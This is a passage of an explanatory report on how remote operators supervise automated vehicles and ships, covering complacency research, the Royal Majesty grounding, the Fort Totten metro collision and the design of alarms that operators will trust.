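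An operator who can see the vehicle's planned path can compare it with the camera view and notice, for instance, that it crosses a hose on the road. Seeing the path can also stop the operator from thinking of alternatives. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment in which many pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer other routes than pilots who received no plan. In the tunnel experiment, the novices stepped in early even though they could see the robot's planned path. All the participants could see it, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped.

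Confidence displays have produced mixed results. Lee and See cite an experiment in which a display showed more and less reliable sources at different levels of brightness, and people gave more weight to the reliable ones. In another, pilots who knew that an aircraft predictor was imperfect divided their attention sensibly between it and the raw data. But Jiang, Sikka and colleagues cite a study in which novices ignored the confidence levels that robots reported. A vehicle's confidence is least useful when the vehicle has misread a scene without detecting the error, because it will report high confidence in a bad path. A warning based on past performance, such as "often wrong at temporary traffic lights", would avoid this problem if the software recognised the type of place.

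Explanations are most useful when the operator can check them. Lee and See recommend showing the automation's intermediate results in a form operators can understand. If a car is waiting because it has classed a cardboard figure outside a shop as a pedestrian, a label on the figure lets the operator spot the mistake at once. A message such as "waiting for a safe gap" sounds reasonable whether the car is right or wrong, so it could raise trust without improving the decision. Mangalindan and Srivastava note that greater transparency often increases trust but can add to workload, and an operator with 40 seconds for a request has little time to read extra information.

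To find out whether a display improves reliance, a centre has to count approvals of safe and unsafe paths separately, as it would when testing failure training. The table gives invented results for 1,000 proposed paths, 50 of them unsafe.

| | No extra display | Detailed picture of the path | Warning where the software is often wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe paths approved (of 950)** | 855 | 912 | 912 |
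| **Unsafe paths approved (of 50)** | 20 | 35 | 10 |
| **All paths approved** | 875 | 947 | 922 |

Both displays increase approvals, and operators would probably report trusting the vehicle more with either. But they approve 15 more unsafe paths with the picture and ten fewer with the warning. A centre that looked only at trust ratings or total approvals would choose the picture. It can test a display properly in a simulator by giving similar operators the same recorded requests with and without it. The requests need to include more unsafe paths than operators would meet in live work, or there will be too few to count.

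## Monitoring vehicles and avoiding overreliance

Operators who monitor vehicles are not prompted to make a judgment, as they are when they receive a proposed path. A vehicle whose software has misread its surroundings may also look just like one that is doing well. Misuse in monitoring therefore tends to occur when operators gradually check less, or keep checking something that can't reveal the fault. It is seldom a deliberate decision to trust the vehicle.

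### Complacency in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. Its reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

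When participants had other work to do, those using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes than those using one whose reliability changed. Participants detected the failures very efficiently when watching the systems was their only task, whether or not the reliability changed.

High reliability can't be the whole explanation, because some of the routines with constant reliability performed poorly throughout. People probably stay aware that a routine can fail when its reliability changes every ten minutes. An operator in a remote operation centre who watches one ship while planning another's voyage is in much the same position as the participants who had several tasks.

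Automation doesn't always make people complacent. In an earlier simulation of air traffic control, researchers found no evidence that a computer aid for spotting conflicts between aircraft made people less alert or worse at detecting the conflicts it missed. When complacency does occur, it affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it, according to Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

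### Why people watch reliable automation less

Some of the reduction in checking is sensible. Suppose that each check costs an operator $c$ in time taken from other work, that faults occur $\lambda$ times an hour, and that an unnoticed fault does damage worth $h$ an hour. An operator who checks every $T$ hours will notice a fault after $T/2$ hours on average, so the total cost per hour is

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}$$

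This is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h}}$$

If each check carries a penalty of 1, a fault occurs every 100 hours and an unnoticed fault carries a penalty of 200 an hour, the operator minimises the total penalty by checking once an hour. If faults become a hundred times rarer, the best interval is ten hours. The total penalty falls from 2 to 0.2 an hour, but a fault now goes unnoticed for five hours on average instead of half an hour. Better automation can therefore reduce the number of faults while increasing the time each one goes unnoticed, even if the operator always checks at the best interval.

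Real operators don't know $\lambda$ and have to judge it from experience. Someone who has never seen a particular fault may treat it as impossible and stop checking for it. Nothing corrects this mistake until the fault occurs, because every uneventful hour seems to confirm that checking is unnecessary.

People also become worse at noticing rare signals the longer they watch for them, even when they are trying. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and they disagree about its cause. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describe two views. Hancock blames the displays used in typical laboratory experiments, which bore people and take away their sense of control. Real workplaces don't necessarily have such displays. Warm and colleagues argue that automation makes the decrement more likely however good the display is, because it turns active controllers into supervisors.

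Another explanation is that watching is hard work and uses up attention. In a 40-minute simulated drive in a partly automated car, people became worse at detecting hazards over time and did worse when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that attention declines regardless of expertise or motivation, and that designers should change the task instead of asking people to try harder.

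The disagreement matters to anyone who buys equipment for a centre, because a better display could solve much of the problem if Hancock is right, whereas Warm's view implies that the operator needs a different job. For now, it is safer to assume that a better display will help but won't make a four-hour watch workable.

### Four hours with little to do

Most laboratory sessions are much shorter than a shift. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues had people supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles planned their own work, sometimes imperfectly, and needed human input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the condition.

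Participants' ability to sustain attention generally declined over the four hours, but they generally reacted faster to events generated by the system. A manager who looked only at response times would have seen an improvement. To answer a prompt quickly, an operator must be at the desk and know which button to press, but need not have been watching beforehand.

In *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, Hart studied how people coped with having little to do in a simulated military mission. Less vigilant operators performed worse, but distraction did not necessarily harm performance if people managed it well. This seems plausible, since an operator who looks away for two minutes and then checks every vehicle may notice more than one who stares at the screen for an hour without taking much in. A rule against all distraction could therefore be counterproductive if the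 vehicles can safely wait two minutes for attention.

### Monitoring a hundred drones or six ships

More recent work with professional pilots seems much more encouraging. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested pilots who supervise deliveries for the drone company Wing, using Wing's own interface and simulator. Each pilot completed two 60-minute trials, one with a target of 25 to 30 drones in the air and one with 80 to 100. Half of each trial was routine. In the other half, pilots had to deal with one crewed aircraft near the drones, then two, then bad weather that required them to pause operations.

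The larger fleet did not significantly increase the pilots' workload, which was mostly in the normal range according to sensors and an eye tracker. Their situation awareness was good to very good throughout. Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse.

That claim is too strong because the results for the larger fleet came from only six pilots, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The pilots also had little chance to become bored, since researchers asked them five questions about their workload or the airspace in every ten-minute block. They also knew roughly when the weather report would change. These conditions are very different from those of a quiet night shift.

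The study shows why the number of vehicles can be a poor measure of monitoring work. The pilots looked mostly at the display of crewed aircraft and relied on the drones to fly themselves. Tripling the number of drones over the same area does not triple the number of crewed aircraft or weather reports. The work would grow much faster if pilots had to check each drone for faults.

Plans for ships usually have the operator check each one. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a "six-ships concept", in which one person supervises up to six ships in quiet open water and spends about ten minutes an hour on each. According to the review, this is unlikely to work because operators have difficulty monitoring even one uncrewed ship effectively with current interfaces. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts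 for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, traces the figure of six to MUNIN, a European research project that ran from 2013 to 2015. MUNIN's researchers expected each operator to supervise fewer ships in complex waters and probably only one during mooring. Because six was a design assumption, a centre should test it before using it to set staffing.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

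On the evening of 10 June 1995, the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground about ten miles east of Nantucket Island while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. The sea was calm and the visibility good. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

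About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver could no longer use satellites, so it switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's heading and speed. Dead reckoning does not account for wind or current, which slowly pushed the ship to the west-southwest. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check for that mark, so the autopilot steered by the estimated positions for over 33 hours.

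An alarm should have revealed the error. It was designed to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from a position the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. But the GPS receiver was now using dead reckoning too, with the same heading and speed, so the two positions agreed almost exactly. The receiver had its own warnings, a series of chirps lasting one second and the small letters "DR" and "SOL" on its screen. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder alarm.

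The officers had several other ways to discover the error:

- **A second navigation system.** Loran-C, which uses radio stations on land, was working and showed the correct position at the grounding site. Two officers said they had compared it with the GPS from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.
- **The depth of the water.** Someone had left the depth alarm at zero, the setting for harbours. At the usual three metres, it might have warned the crew 40 minutes before the grounding.
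- **Buoys.** The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. He could not confirm it by eye because of glare from the setting sun, and he did not mention this to the officer who relieved him.
- **The lookouts.** They reported a yellow light, red lights and finally blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.
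- **The radar.** A 12-mile range would have shown Nantucket, but the second officer had reduced it to six.

The second officer also failed to find the next buoy, but told the captain that he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The captain visited the bridge, looked at the map display and the positions on the chart, and left satisfied.

The four experienced sailors believed the display for two reasons. The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and earlier failures had set off the alarm, so they took silence to mean that all was well. The map was also detailed and convincing. In the NTSB's words, the officers were "sailing the map display". They plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart contained the same error and agreed with the screen.

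Each of the later clues could have had an innocent explanation, but together they were strong evidence that the position was wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the position is wrong on one voyage in 2,000, and that each clue is 20 times as likely when the position is wrong as when it is right. One clue then raises the probability of an error to about 1 per cent, a second independent clue raises it to 17 per cent, and a third to 80 per cent. The second officer alone knew of at least three clues: the missing buoy, the unexpected lights and the blue and white water. The captain knew of none of them because his officers did not report them to him.

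The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with the cruise line's failure to train them properly, flaws in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's inaction. The officers misused the automation, but other people's decisions about training, design and procedures had made that misuse much easier.

### What a shore operator would have seen

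A remote operator might well have done worse than the crew. The table describes a hypothetical centre that received only the picture on the ship's main console.

| Source | On the ship | In the centre |
|---|---|---|
| **Map display** | Ship on its planned track | The same |
| **GPS receiver** | A short chirp, then "DR" and "SOL" in small letters | Nothing, because the console did not show the change |
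| **Position alarm** | Silent | Silent |
| **Loran-C** | Correct position, in the chart room | Nothing |
| **Water depth** | Available on the console, but not selected | Available only if the operator could select it |
| **Lights and white water** | Reported by the lookouts | Nothing without good cameras |
| **Radar** | Nantucket visible at 12 miles | Visible only if the operator could widen the range |

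An operator with six ships who checked this one every hour would have seen it shown on course more than 30 times in a row, and checking the same screen more carefully would not have helped.

A centre could still have caught the error if the ship had sent its raw data. Software ashore could have read the "invalid" mark, or compared the GPS and Loran-C positions and raised an alert when they disagreed. The NTSB thought a comparison like this on the ship might have prevented the accident. For any vehicle, a modern centre can check what would look different on the operator's screen if the vehicle's main position estimate were wrong.

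### When is a missed failure complacency?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the usual practice of diagnosing complacency from missed failures. People with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. A missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the operator checked less often than they should have. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh inferred complacency from how many failures people detected, which doesn't show whether those people checked often enough.

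The six-ship schedule shows how much the objection matters. Suppose a fault is visible for 15 minutes before it causes damage, and the operator recognises it as soon as they look. An operator who spends ten minutes an hour on each ship can divide that time in different ways.

| Looks at each ship per hour | Longest gap | Faults caught in time |
|---|---|---|
| **One of 10 minutes** | 50 minutes | 42% |
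| **Two of 5 minutes** | 25 minutes | 67% |
| **Ten of 1 minute** | 5 minutes | 100% |

An operator who follows the first schedule exactly will miss more than half of these faults. The schedule causes these misses, so it would be unfair to call the operator complacent, and retraining would not help. Short looks also have a drawback, because an operator needs some time to understand each ship's situation after switching to it and may not recognise a slow drift in one minute.

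*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies the objection to a flight simulation with several tasks. It calculates the best way for participants to divide their attention, then measures how far their behaviour fell short of it. The best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was, unlike in the cost formula above, so a centre has to work out the standard for its own task. People with constantly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time, which is the opposite of what one would expect if complacency had been the cause.

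A missed fault is not enough to blame an operator, because catching one depends partly on chance. It is fairer to judge operators by how often they check. For example, two operators might be required to check a vehicle every ten minutes for a fault that is visible for six. The first checks every ten minutes and has a 60 per cent chance of catching it, while the second checks every 20 minutes and has a 30 per cent chance. If each meets one such fault, there is a 12 per cent chance that the second operator catches it and the first doesn't. A manager who judged them by results would then retrain the wrong person.

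To judge an operator properly, an investigator needs a standard that the centre set before the incident and a record of what the operator looked at. Eye tracking gives the best record, but logs of which vehicle and camera the operator selected may be enough. If the operator met the standard, the centre should change the standard or the display. If the operator did not meet it, the investigator should ask whether there was time to do so, since an operator may fall behind when, for example, three ships need help at once.

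The officers of the *Royal Majesty* checked the ship's position every hour, and checking the GPS more often would not have helped them. The standard therefore has to specify which sources operators should compare, as well as how often.

### Countermeasures

**Making the vehicle's state obvious** has the clearest justification, because the *Royal Majesty* shows what can happen when a change of state is nearly invisible. The NTSB wanted critical alarms to continue until someone silences them. Position on the screen also matters, because people who watch banks of dials are influenced by how conspicuous a dial is, how much effort it takes to see and how fast it changes. A notice that a vehicle has lost its satellite position belongs beside the map that depends on that position.

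A display can also use touch. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor one simulated car or drone at a time while up to three other vehicles converged on it. Participants saw camera pictures, wore a vest that vibrated on the side of the hazard, or had both. They rated their situation awareness higher when they wore the vest, alone or with the pictures, than when they had only pictures, and their workload was no greater.

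These were ratings, and people who felt a clear vibration may just have been more confident. The hazards also appeared after about ten seconds, so the experiment provides little evidence about long watches. A more basic limitation is that the simulator had the location of every hazard. A real vest could signal only what the vehicle had detected, so it would not vibrate for hazards the vehicle had missed, which is when an operator is most needed.

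**Brief returns to manual work** make operators look at the raw information again. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss adaptive automation in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, as a way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing problems such as complacency. Few remote operators can take over the steering, but a centre could hide the software's fault warnings from an operator for ten minutes, ask them to judge each vehicle from the cameras and instruments, and then reveal the software's assessment. The software should keep running during this time, and a colleague should see its warnings. The 1993 experiments, which found a benefit from changing reliability, offer some indirect support. However, the manual work has to use an independent source. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers plotted positions by hand until the ship ran aground, but those positions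 came from the same source the automation used.

**Planted test events** give operators more faults to notice. An operator who would meet one real silent fault a year would have 211 chances to notice one if a test were planted on each of 210 shifts. The evidence is again mostly indirect. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) tested a related idea, sending alerts at varying rates to people supervising several simulated vehicles. Each person did one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed useful for people who were distracted much of the time, but perhaps not for those who could sustain their attention. A centre could therefore send more tests to operators who have stopped looking around, and fewer to the rest.

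Planted events also measure how well operators monitor, which response times can't do. They need to resemble the faults that matter, such as a position that drifts slowly away from the radar picture, because an operator can notice a flashing red icon without monitoring closely. The false data should appear only on the operator's screen, never reach the vehicle, and disappear at once if something real happens. Small samples can mislead here too. If an operator catches 18 of 20 planted faults, the measured detection rate is 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 per cent.

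Rotating operators between tasks is worthwhile because performance in the 1993 experiments diverged after only about 20 minutes. Moving from one quiet ship to another may not help much, so the new task should be different. Porathe suggests mixing port entrances and busy waters with open-sea passages in each operator's shift, and giving the automation the time the operator will need to respond at each stage. Rotation also creates more handovers, and operators can fail to pass on a clue at each one. The departing operator should report anything they expected to see but could not confirm, which the *Royal Majesty*'s chief officer did not do.

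A second watcher is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Parasuraman and Manzey report that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. The *Royal Majesty*'s captain checked on his officers repeatedly, but he looked at the same map they did. A second person helps most when they use a different source of information from the first.

**Replacing monitoring with requests for help** frees operators from continuous watching and is the better arrangement for most road vehicles, but it works only if the vehicle can detect its own faults. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot would never have sent a request, because it wrongly calculated that the ship was within 200 metres of its track. A centre that relies on requests therefore still needs an independent check on each vehicle, such as software ashore that compares a ship's reported position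 with radar or a second receiver.

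## Setting alarms and preventing disuse

An independent check on a vehicle helps only if somebody responds to its alarms. Every check is sometimes wrong, and if most of its alarms are false, operators respond late or stop responding. Parasuraman and Riley traced this disuse to neglect of the base rate.

### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a fleet of robotaxis has a detector for flooded roads. It catches 99 per cent of floods and raises a false alarm on only 1 per cent of dry stretches. The base rate is one flooded stretch in 1,000. In 100,000 checks, the cars meet 100 floods, and the detector catches 99 of them. They also meet 99,900 dry stretches, and it raises an alarm on 999 of those. The share of alarms that are true is therefore

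$$\frac{99}{99 + 999} \approx 9\%$$

A supplier could truthfully call this detector 99 per cent accurate, even though ten of every eleven alarms (91 per cent) are false. The false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is the share of dry roads that set off an alarm, but the operator notices the share of alarms that come from dry roads.

For a detector that catches a share $h$ of hazards, with a false-alarm rate $f$ and a base rate $b$, the general formula is

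$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)}$$

A designer can change $h$ and $f$ by moving the threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before the alarm sounds. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more floods but raises more false alarms. The table shows the effect for this detector, assuming its readings from flooded and dry roads follow two bell curves of equal width.

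| Floods caught | False alarms per 100,000 checks | True alarms if 1 stretch in 100 is flooded | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **99.9%** | 5,900 | 15% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| **99%** | 999 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| **95%** | 131 | 88% | 42% | 7% |
| **90%** | 37 | 96% | 71% | 19% |

(The false alarms are for a base rate of 1 in 1,000.)

The base rate, or how often hazards occur, matters as much as the threshold. If half the detector's alarms are true in a wet month, only about one in eleven will be true in a month when floods are ten times rarer, even if the detector is unchanged. Alarms also become less believable as a fleet becomes safer, because hazards become rarer.

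A designer who thinks only about missed floods will choose the setting in the top row. In every 100,000 checks, that setting catches about one more flood than the setting in the second row and raises 4,900 more alarms. Whether it makes the fleet safer depends on how operators respond to those alarms.

### Compliance and reliance

The psychologist Joachim Meyer separated two responses to an alarm system. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting as long as there is no alert. (Reliance has a narrower meaning here than in the general question of whether to rely on a vehicle.)

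An operator can lack compliance without lacking reliance, or the reverse. An operator who ignores flood alarms lacks compliance, while one who keeps checking the road cameras when the detector is silent lacks reliance and has less time for other vehicles. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. With the flood detector at its original setting, a rational operator would doubt its alarms but trust its silence completely, because silence is wrong only about once in 99,000 times.

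People don't seem to keep compliance and reliance fully separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

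| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average time to report a failure (seconds)** | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| **Same, when the alarm had sounded correctly** | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| **Ability to tell failures from normal readings (higher is better)** | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Misses did not reduce compliance. When an alarm that missed some failures did sound, students reacted as fast as those with a perfect alarm. False alarms made students react about four times slower and do the job worse than students with no alarm. False alarms also reduced reliance. Before any alarm had sounded, students in the false-alarm group already steered worse than those with a perfect alarm, apparently because they were watching the gauge, which was unnecessary because their alarm never missed a failure.

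An earlier drone simulation by Dixon and Wickens had pointed the same way, but its evidence was too weak to be conclusive. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues then tracked the eye movements of people flying a simulated drone. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms made the pilots look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks.

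One possible reason is that people notice false alarms but may never notice a miss, so false alarms can make them distrust the whole system. But the false-alarm group also heard nine times as many alarms as the group with misses, and the interruptions alone may have disturbed their steering. The experiment also doesn't show that misses are harmless. The students knew that their alarm missed most failures, so they watched the gauge themselves, which an operator with a thousand cars can't do.

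### When people ignore alarms

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. In every group, the alarm caught 80 per cent of faulty containers and raised a false alarm on 40 per cent of good ones. Only the proportion of faulty containers differed between groups, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10 to 90 per cent.

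In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, those whose alarms were true 10 per cent of the time responded to about 16 per cent of them, while those whose alarms were true at least 70 per cent of the time responded to nearly all. In the groups where no more than half the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 participants ignored over 90 per cent of their alarms, a pattern researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

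At these response rates, setting the flood detector to catch more floods can result in operators acting on fewer. At the 99 per cent setting, about 9 per cent of alarms are true. If operators responded to 16 per cent of alarms and couldn't tell true from false, they would act on about 16 of every 100 floods. At the 90 per cent setting, the detector misses ten floods instead of one, but operators would act on more than 80. The comparison is rough, because the students lost the same number of points for a miss as for a false alarm. Operators who know that a miss could drown someone would probably respond more often.

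In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm against other data, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90 per cent of alarms were false, people checked most of them and made the right decision 98 per cent of the time. But the groups with mostly false alarms completed about a fifth less of their other work than similar groups in the first experiment. Nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference. When a third task was added, however, participants in the group where only 10 per cent of alarms were true ignored most alarms.

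Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms reduced reliance. Manzey and colleagues found no sign of this, though they had not designed their experiments to detect it. When participants could check whether silence was right, a few misses made them check much more often. They hardly ever checked when silence was right 98 per cent of the time, but they checked about 40 per cent of the time when that figure fell to 93 per cent.

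### Disuse in real control rooms

On 22 June 2009, a Washington metro train hit a stationary train near Fort Totten station because a track circuit, which detects trains electrically, had stopped detecting them. The circuit had missed almost every train for five days. The NTSB found that these failures would have set off alarms in the control centre, which also received about 8,000 other track-circuit alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds. The metro authority had classed such alarms as minor, so the computer deleted them after a minute if nobody acknowledged them. The NTSB concluded that so many alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, who could not have been expected to know a collision was coming.

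This is strong evidence against the alarm system but weaker evidence of disuse. The NTSB inferred the controllers' state of mind from the number of alarms, and it was unclear how controllers were supposed to respond to one. Alarms also deleted themselves, which suggests that the designers largely treated them as safe to ignore.

Some operators switch alarms off. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined 315 alerts that warned West African controllers of two aircraft getting too close. Experts judged 313 of them false. In 229 cases, the system had plotted a single aircraft twice and treated the two plots as separate aircraft. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 27 per cent said they inhibited the alerts, and the rest said they analysed them before acknowledging them. The alerts came only about once a day, so even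 infrequent alarms can lose credibility. No incident followed, perhaps because the controllers had other, more reliable warnings.

A larger study of controllers' actual behaviour, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), found no disuse. It used radar records of 497 alerts at five American centres, 47 per cent of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert sounded. This fits the second chemical-plant experiment, because the controllers already knew the traffic situation and could tell whether an alert made sense. A remote operator who is helping one car when an alarm comes from another doesn't have that knowledge of the second car's situation.

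Overriding a sound manoeuvre is harder to document. The driver of the stationary train at Fort Totten had repeatedly broken the rules by refusing to use automatic mode, because he doubted that it would stop properly at stations. The NTSB found that he had offered no evidence to justify this. He was driving well below the authorised speed, so when the faulty circuit cut off his speed commands, the train stopped entirely inside that circuit, where the system couldn't detect it. His distrust did not cause the fault, and a train slowed by congestion could have stopped there too.

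Nobody outside the robotaxi companies can count how often their operators reject sound paths or stop cars that could have gone on. Novices helped simulated robots too early, which suggests that it happens. The flood of confirmation requests in San Francisco also held up cars that could probably have continued, but those delays came from caution in the software rather than an operator's distrust. Even in air traffic control, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) noted many anecdotes about needless alerts but few formal studies.

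### Making alarms worth answering

Repairing whatever produces the false alarms is often the easiest remedy. About 100 of the Washington metro's 3,000 track circuits caused most of its track-circuit alarms. A centre can rank its own alarms by vehicle, sensor and location, and repair the most frequent sources first.

Unlike false alarms, nuisance alarms are technically correct, but they continue after the operator has dealt with the problem. Diack and colleagues explain that this happens when the software doesn't recognise the controller's solution. The software has to account for what the operator has already done, so better sensors won't fix the problem.

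The chemical-plant experiments also support giving operators a quick way to check each alarm. A flood alarm should open with the camera view that triggered it, and the centre needs enough staff so that operators have time to look at it.

Telling operators how trustworthy an alarm is may also help. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment in which this reduced the cry-wolf effect. But it can't make up for a bad alarm. Manzey and colleagues told their participants exactly how reliable the alarms were, and many still ignored most of them, which was reasonable.

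**Likelihood alarms** have more than one level, depending on how strong the evidence is. The flood detector could give an urgent alarm at its 90 per cent setting and a milder alert for anything between that and its 99 per cent setting. In 100,000 checks, it would produce the following:

| | Floods | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Urgent alarm** | 90 | 37 | 71% |
| **Mild alert** | 9 | 962 | 1% |

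Operators can now trust the detector's urgent alarms, although the detector is no better than before. Manzey and colleagues report that likelihood alarms have improved decisions when people had no other information to check. But nine floods are now among almost a thousand mild alerts, which operators will be tempted to ignore. A centre could have the car slow down automatically on a mild alert, or have software look for a second source of evidence.

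### Alarms for a whole fleet

A fleet can supply that second source. If one car reports a flood, the chance that it is real is 9 per cent. If another car reports one in the same place and its errors are independent of the first car's, the chance rises to 91 per cent. If the second car passes without an alarm, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent. But the errors of cars with the same software are not fully independent. Shiny new asphalt that triggers a false alarm in one car may do so in all of them, so a rain gauge or a different type of sensor is better evidence than ten identical cars.

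Grouping alarms by cause reduces what operators have to read. If twelve cars report the same flooded street, the screen should show one entry that lists all twelve. At Fort Totten, grouping by circuit might have reduced thousands of weekly messages to a list of about a hundred faulty circuits. A newly faulty circuit that repeatedly failed to detect trains would have been easier to spot on that list.

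Repeated alarms can be informative even if each one looks trivial. Porathe describes how the cruise ship *Viking Sky* logged 18 low-oil alarms from its four generators in about four hours one morning in March 2019, each of which cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm off Norway, the generators shut down and the ship drifted to within a ship's length of grounding. The alarms seem to have been an early sign that the generators were short of oil, although an alarm that keeps clearing itself looks false. Software could have grouped the 18 alarms into one warning that became more urgent with each repetition.

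Grouping alarms can also hide an exception. Forty cars waiting at unlit traffic signals may belong in one group, but a car standing on a railway crossing needs its own alarm.

That alarm should also come first, because an alarm's priority should depend on how bad the consequences could be and how soon somebody has to act. The Washington metro classed its track-circuit alarms as minor because there were so many of them, even though some indicated that a circuit might be failing to detect a train, which is about the most serious fault a railway can have. An alarm that is usually false needs repair, and giving it a lower priority only makes it easier to ignore when it is true.

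### Porathe's proposals for ships

An operator ashore may have spent hours on other work when an alarm sounds. Porathe proposes a screen that shows only the information the operator needs to catch up. In Porathe's example, another ship is approaching from the left and should give way. An orange border indicates a warning that needs no manual action, and an icon shows the other ship as it would look from the bridge. The screen also gives the weather, the ship's own analysis and the manoeuvre it recommends. A shrinking pie chart shows the time left before the ship carries out that manoeuvre by itself. The operator can click on an alternative or, as a last resort, take manual control.

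Porathe argues that the automation should never hand the ship to an unprepared operator. Each operator would have a readiness level, which indicates how long they are likely to need before they can respond. The ship could then raise the alarm early enough for them to prepare, and would still have a plan if nobody replied or the connection failed.

The design should discourage disuse, because operators can see why the alarm sounded and judge whether it makes sense. But it could encourage misuse, because the recommended manoeuvre is already on the screen and an operator who does nothing accepts it. After a hundred sensible recommendations, many people would probably let the countdown run without reading the analysis. Porathe acknowledges that the screen depends on the ship understanding the situation, which it won't always do. The design is a concept, and Porathe reports no test of it with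 operators.

### When a miss would be catastrophic

Designers often accept false alarms on purpose. Diack and colleagues note that the air traffic system's software is meant to give a false alert rather than miss a conflict. The arithmetic supports this for any single alarm, which is worth checking if

$$\text{share of alarms that are true} \times \text{loss from a miss} > \text{cost of a check}$$

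If a car driving into a flood is 10,000 times as bad as a 40-second check, even an alarm that is true once in 5,000 times is worth checking. At every setting, the flood detector's alarms are true more than often enough to justify a check.

The test assumes that operators have time to look at each alarm and still bother to do so. Suppose the fleet makes 100,000 checks a day and each alarm takes 40 seconds. At the 99 per cent setting, the alarms occupy half a desk around the clock. At 99.9 per cent, they occupy nearly three, and each additional flood caught takes about 60 hours of work. The higher setting may be worth the expense if the centre hires the extra staff. If it gives the alarms to operators who are already busy, those operators are likely to start ignoring alarms, including some true ones.

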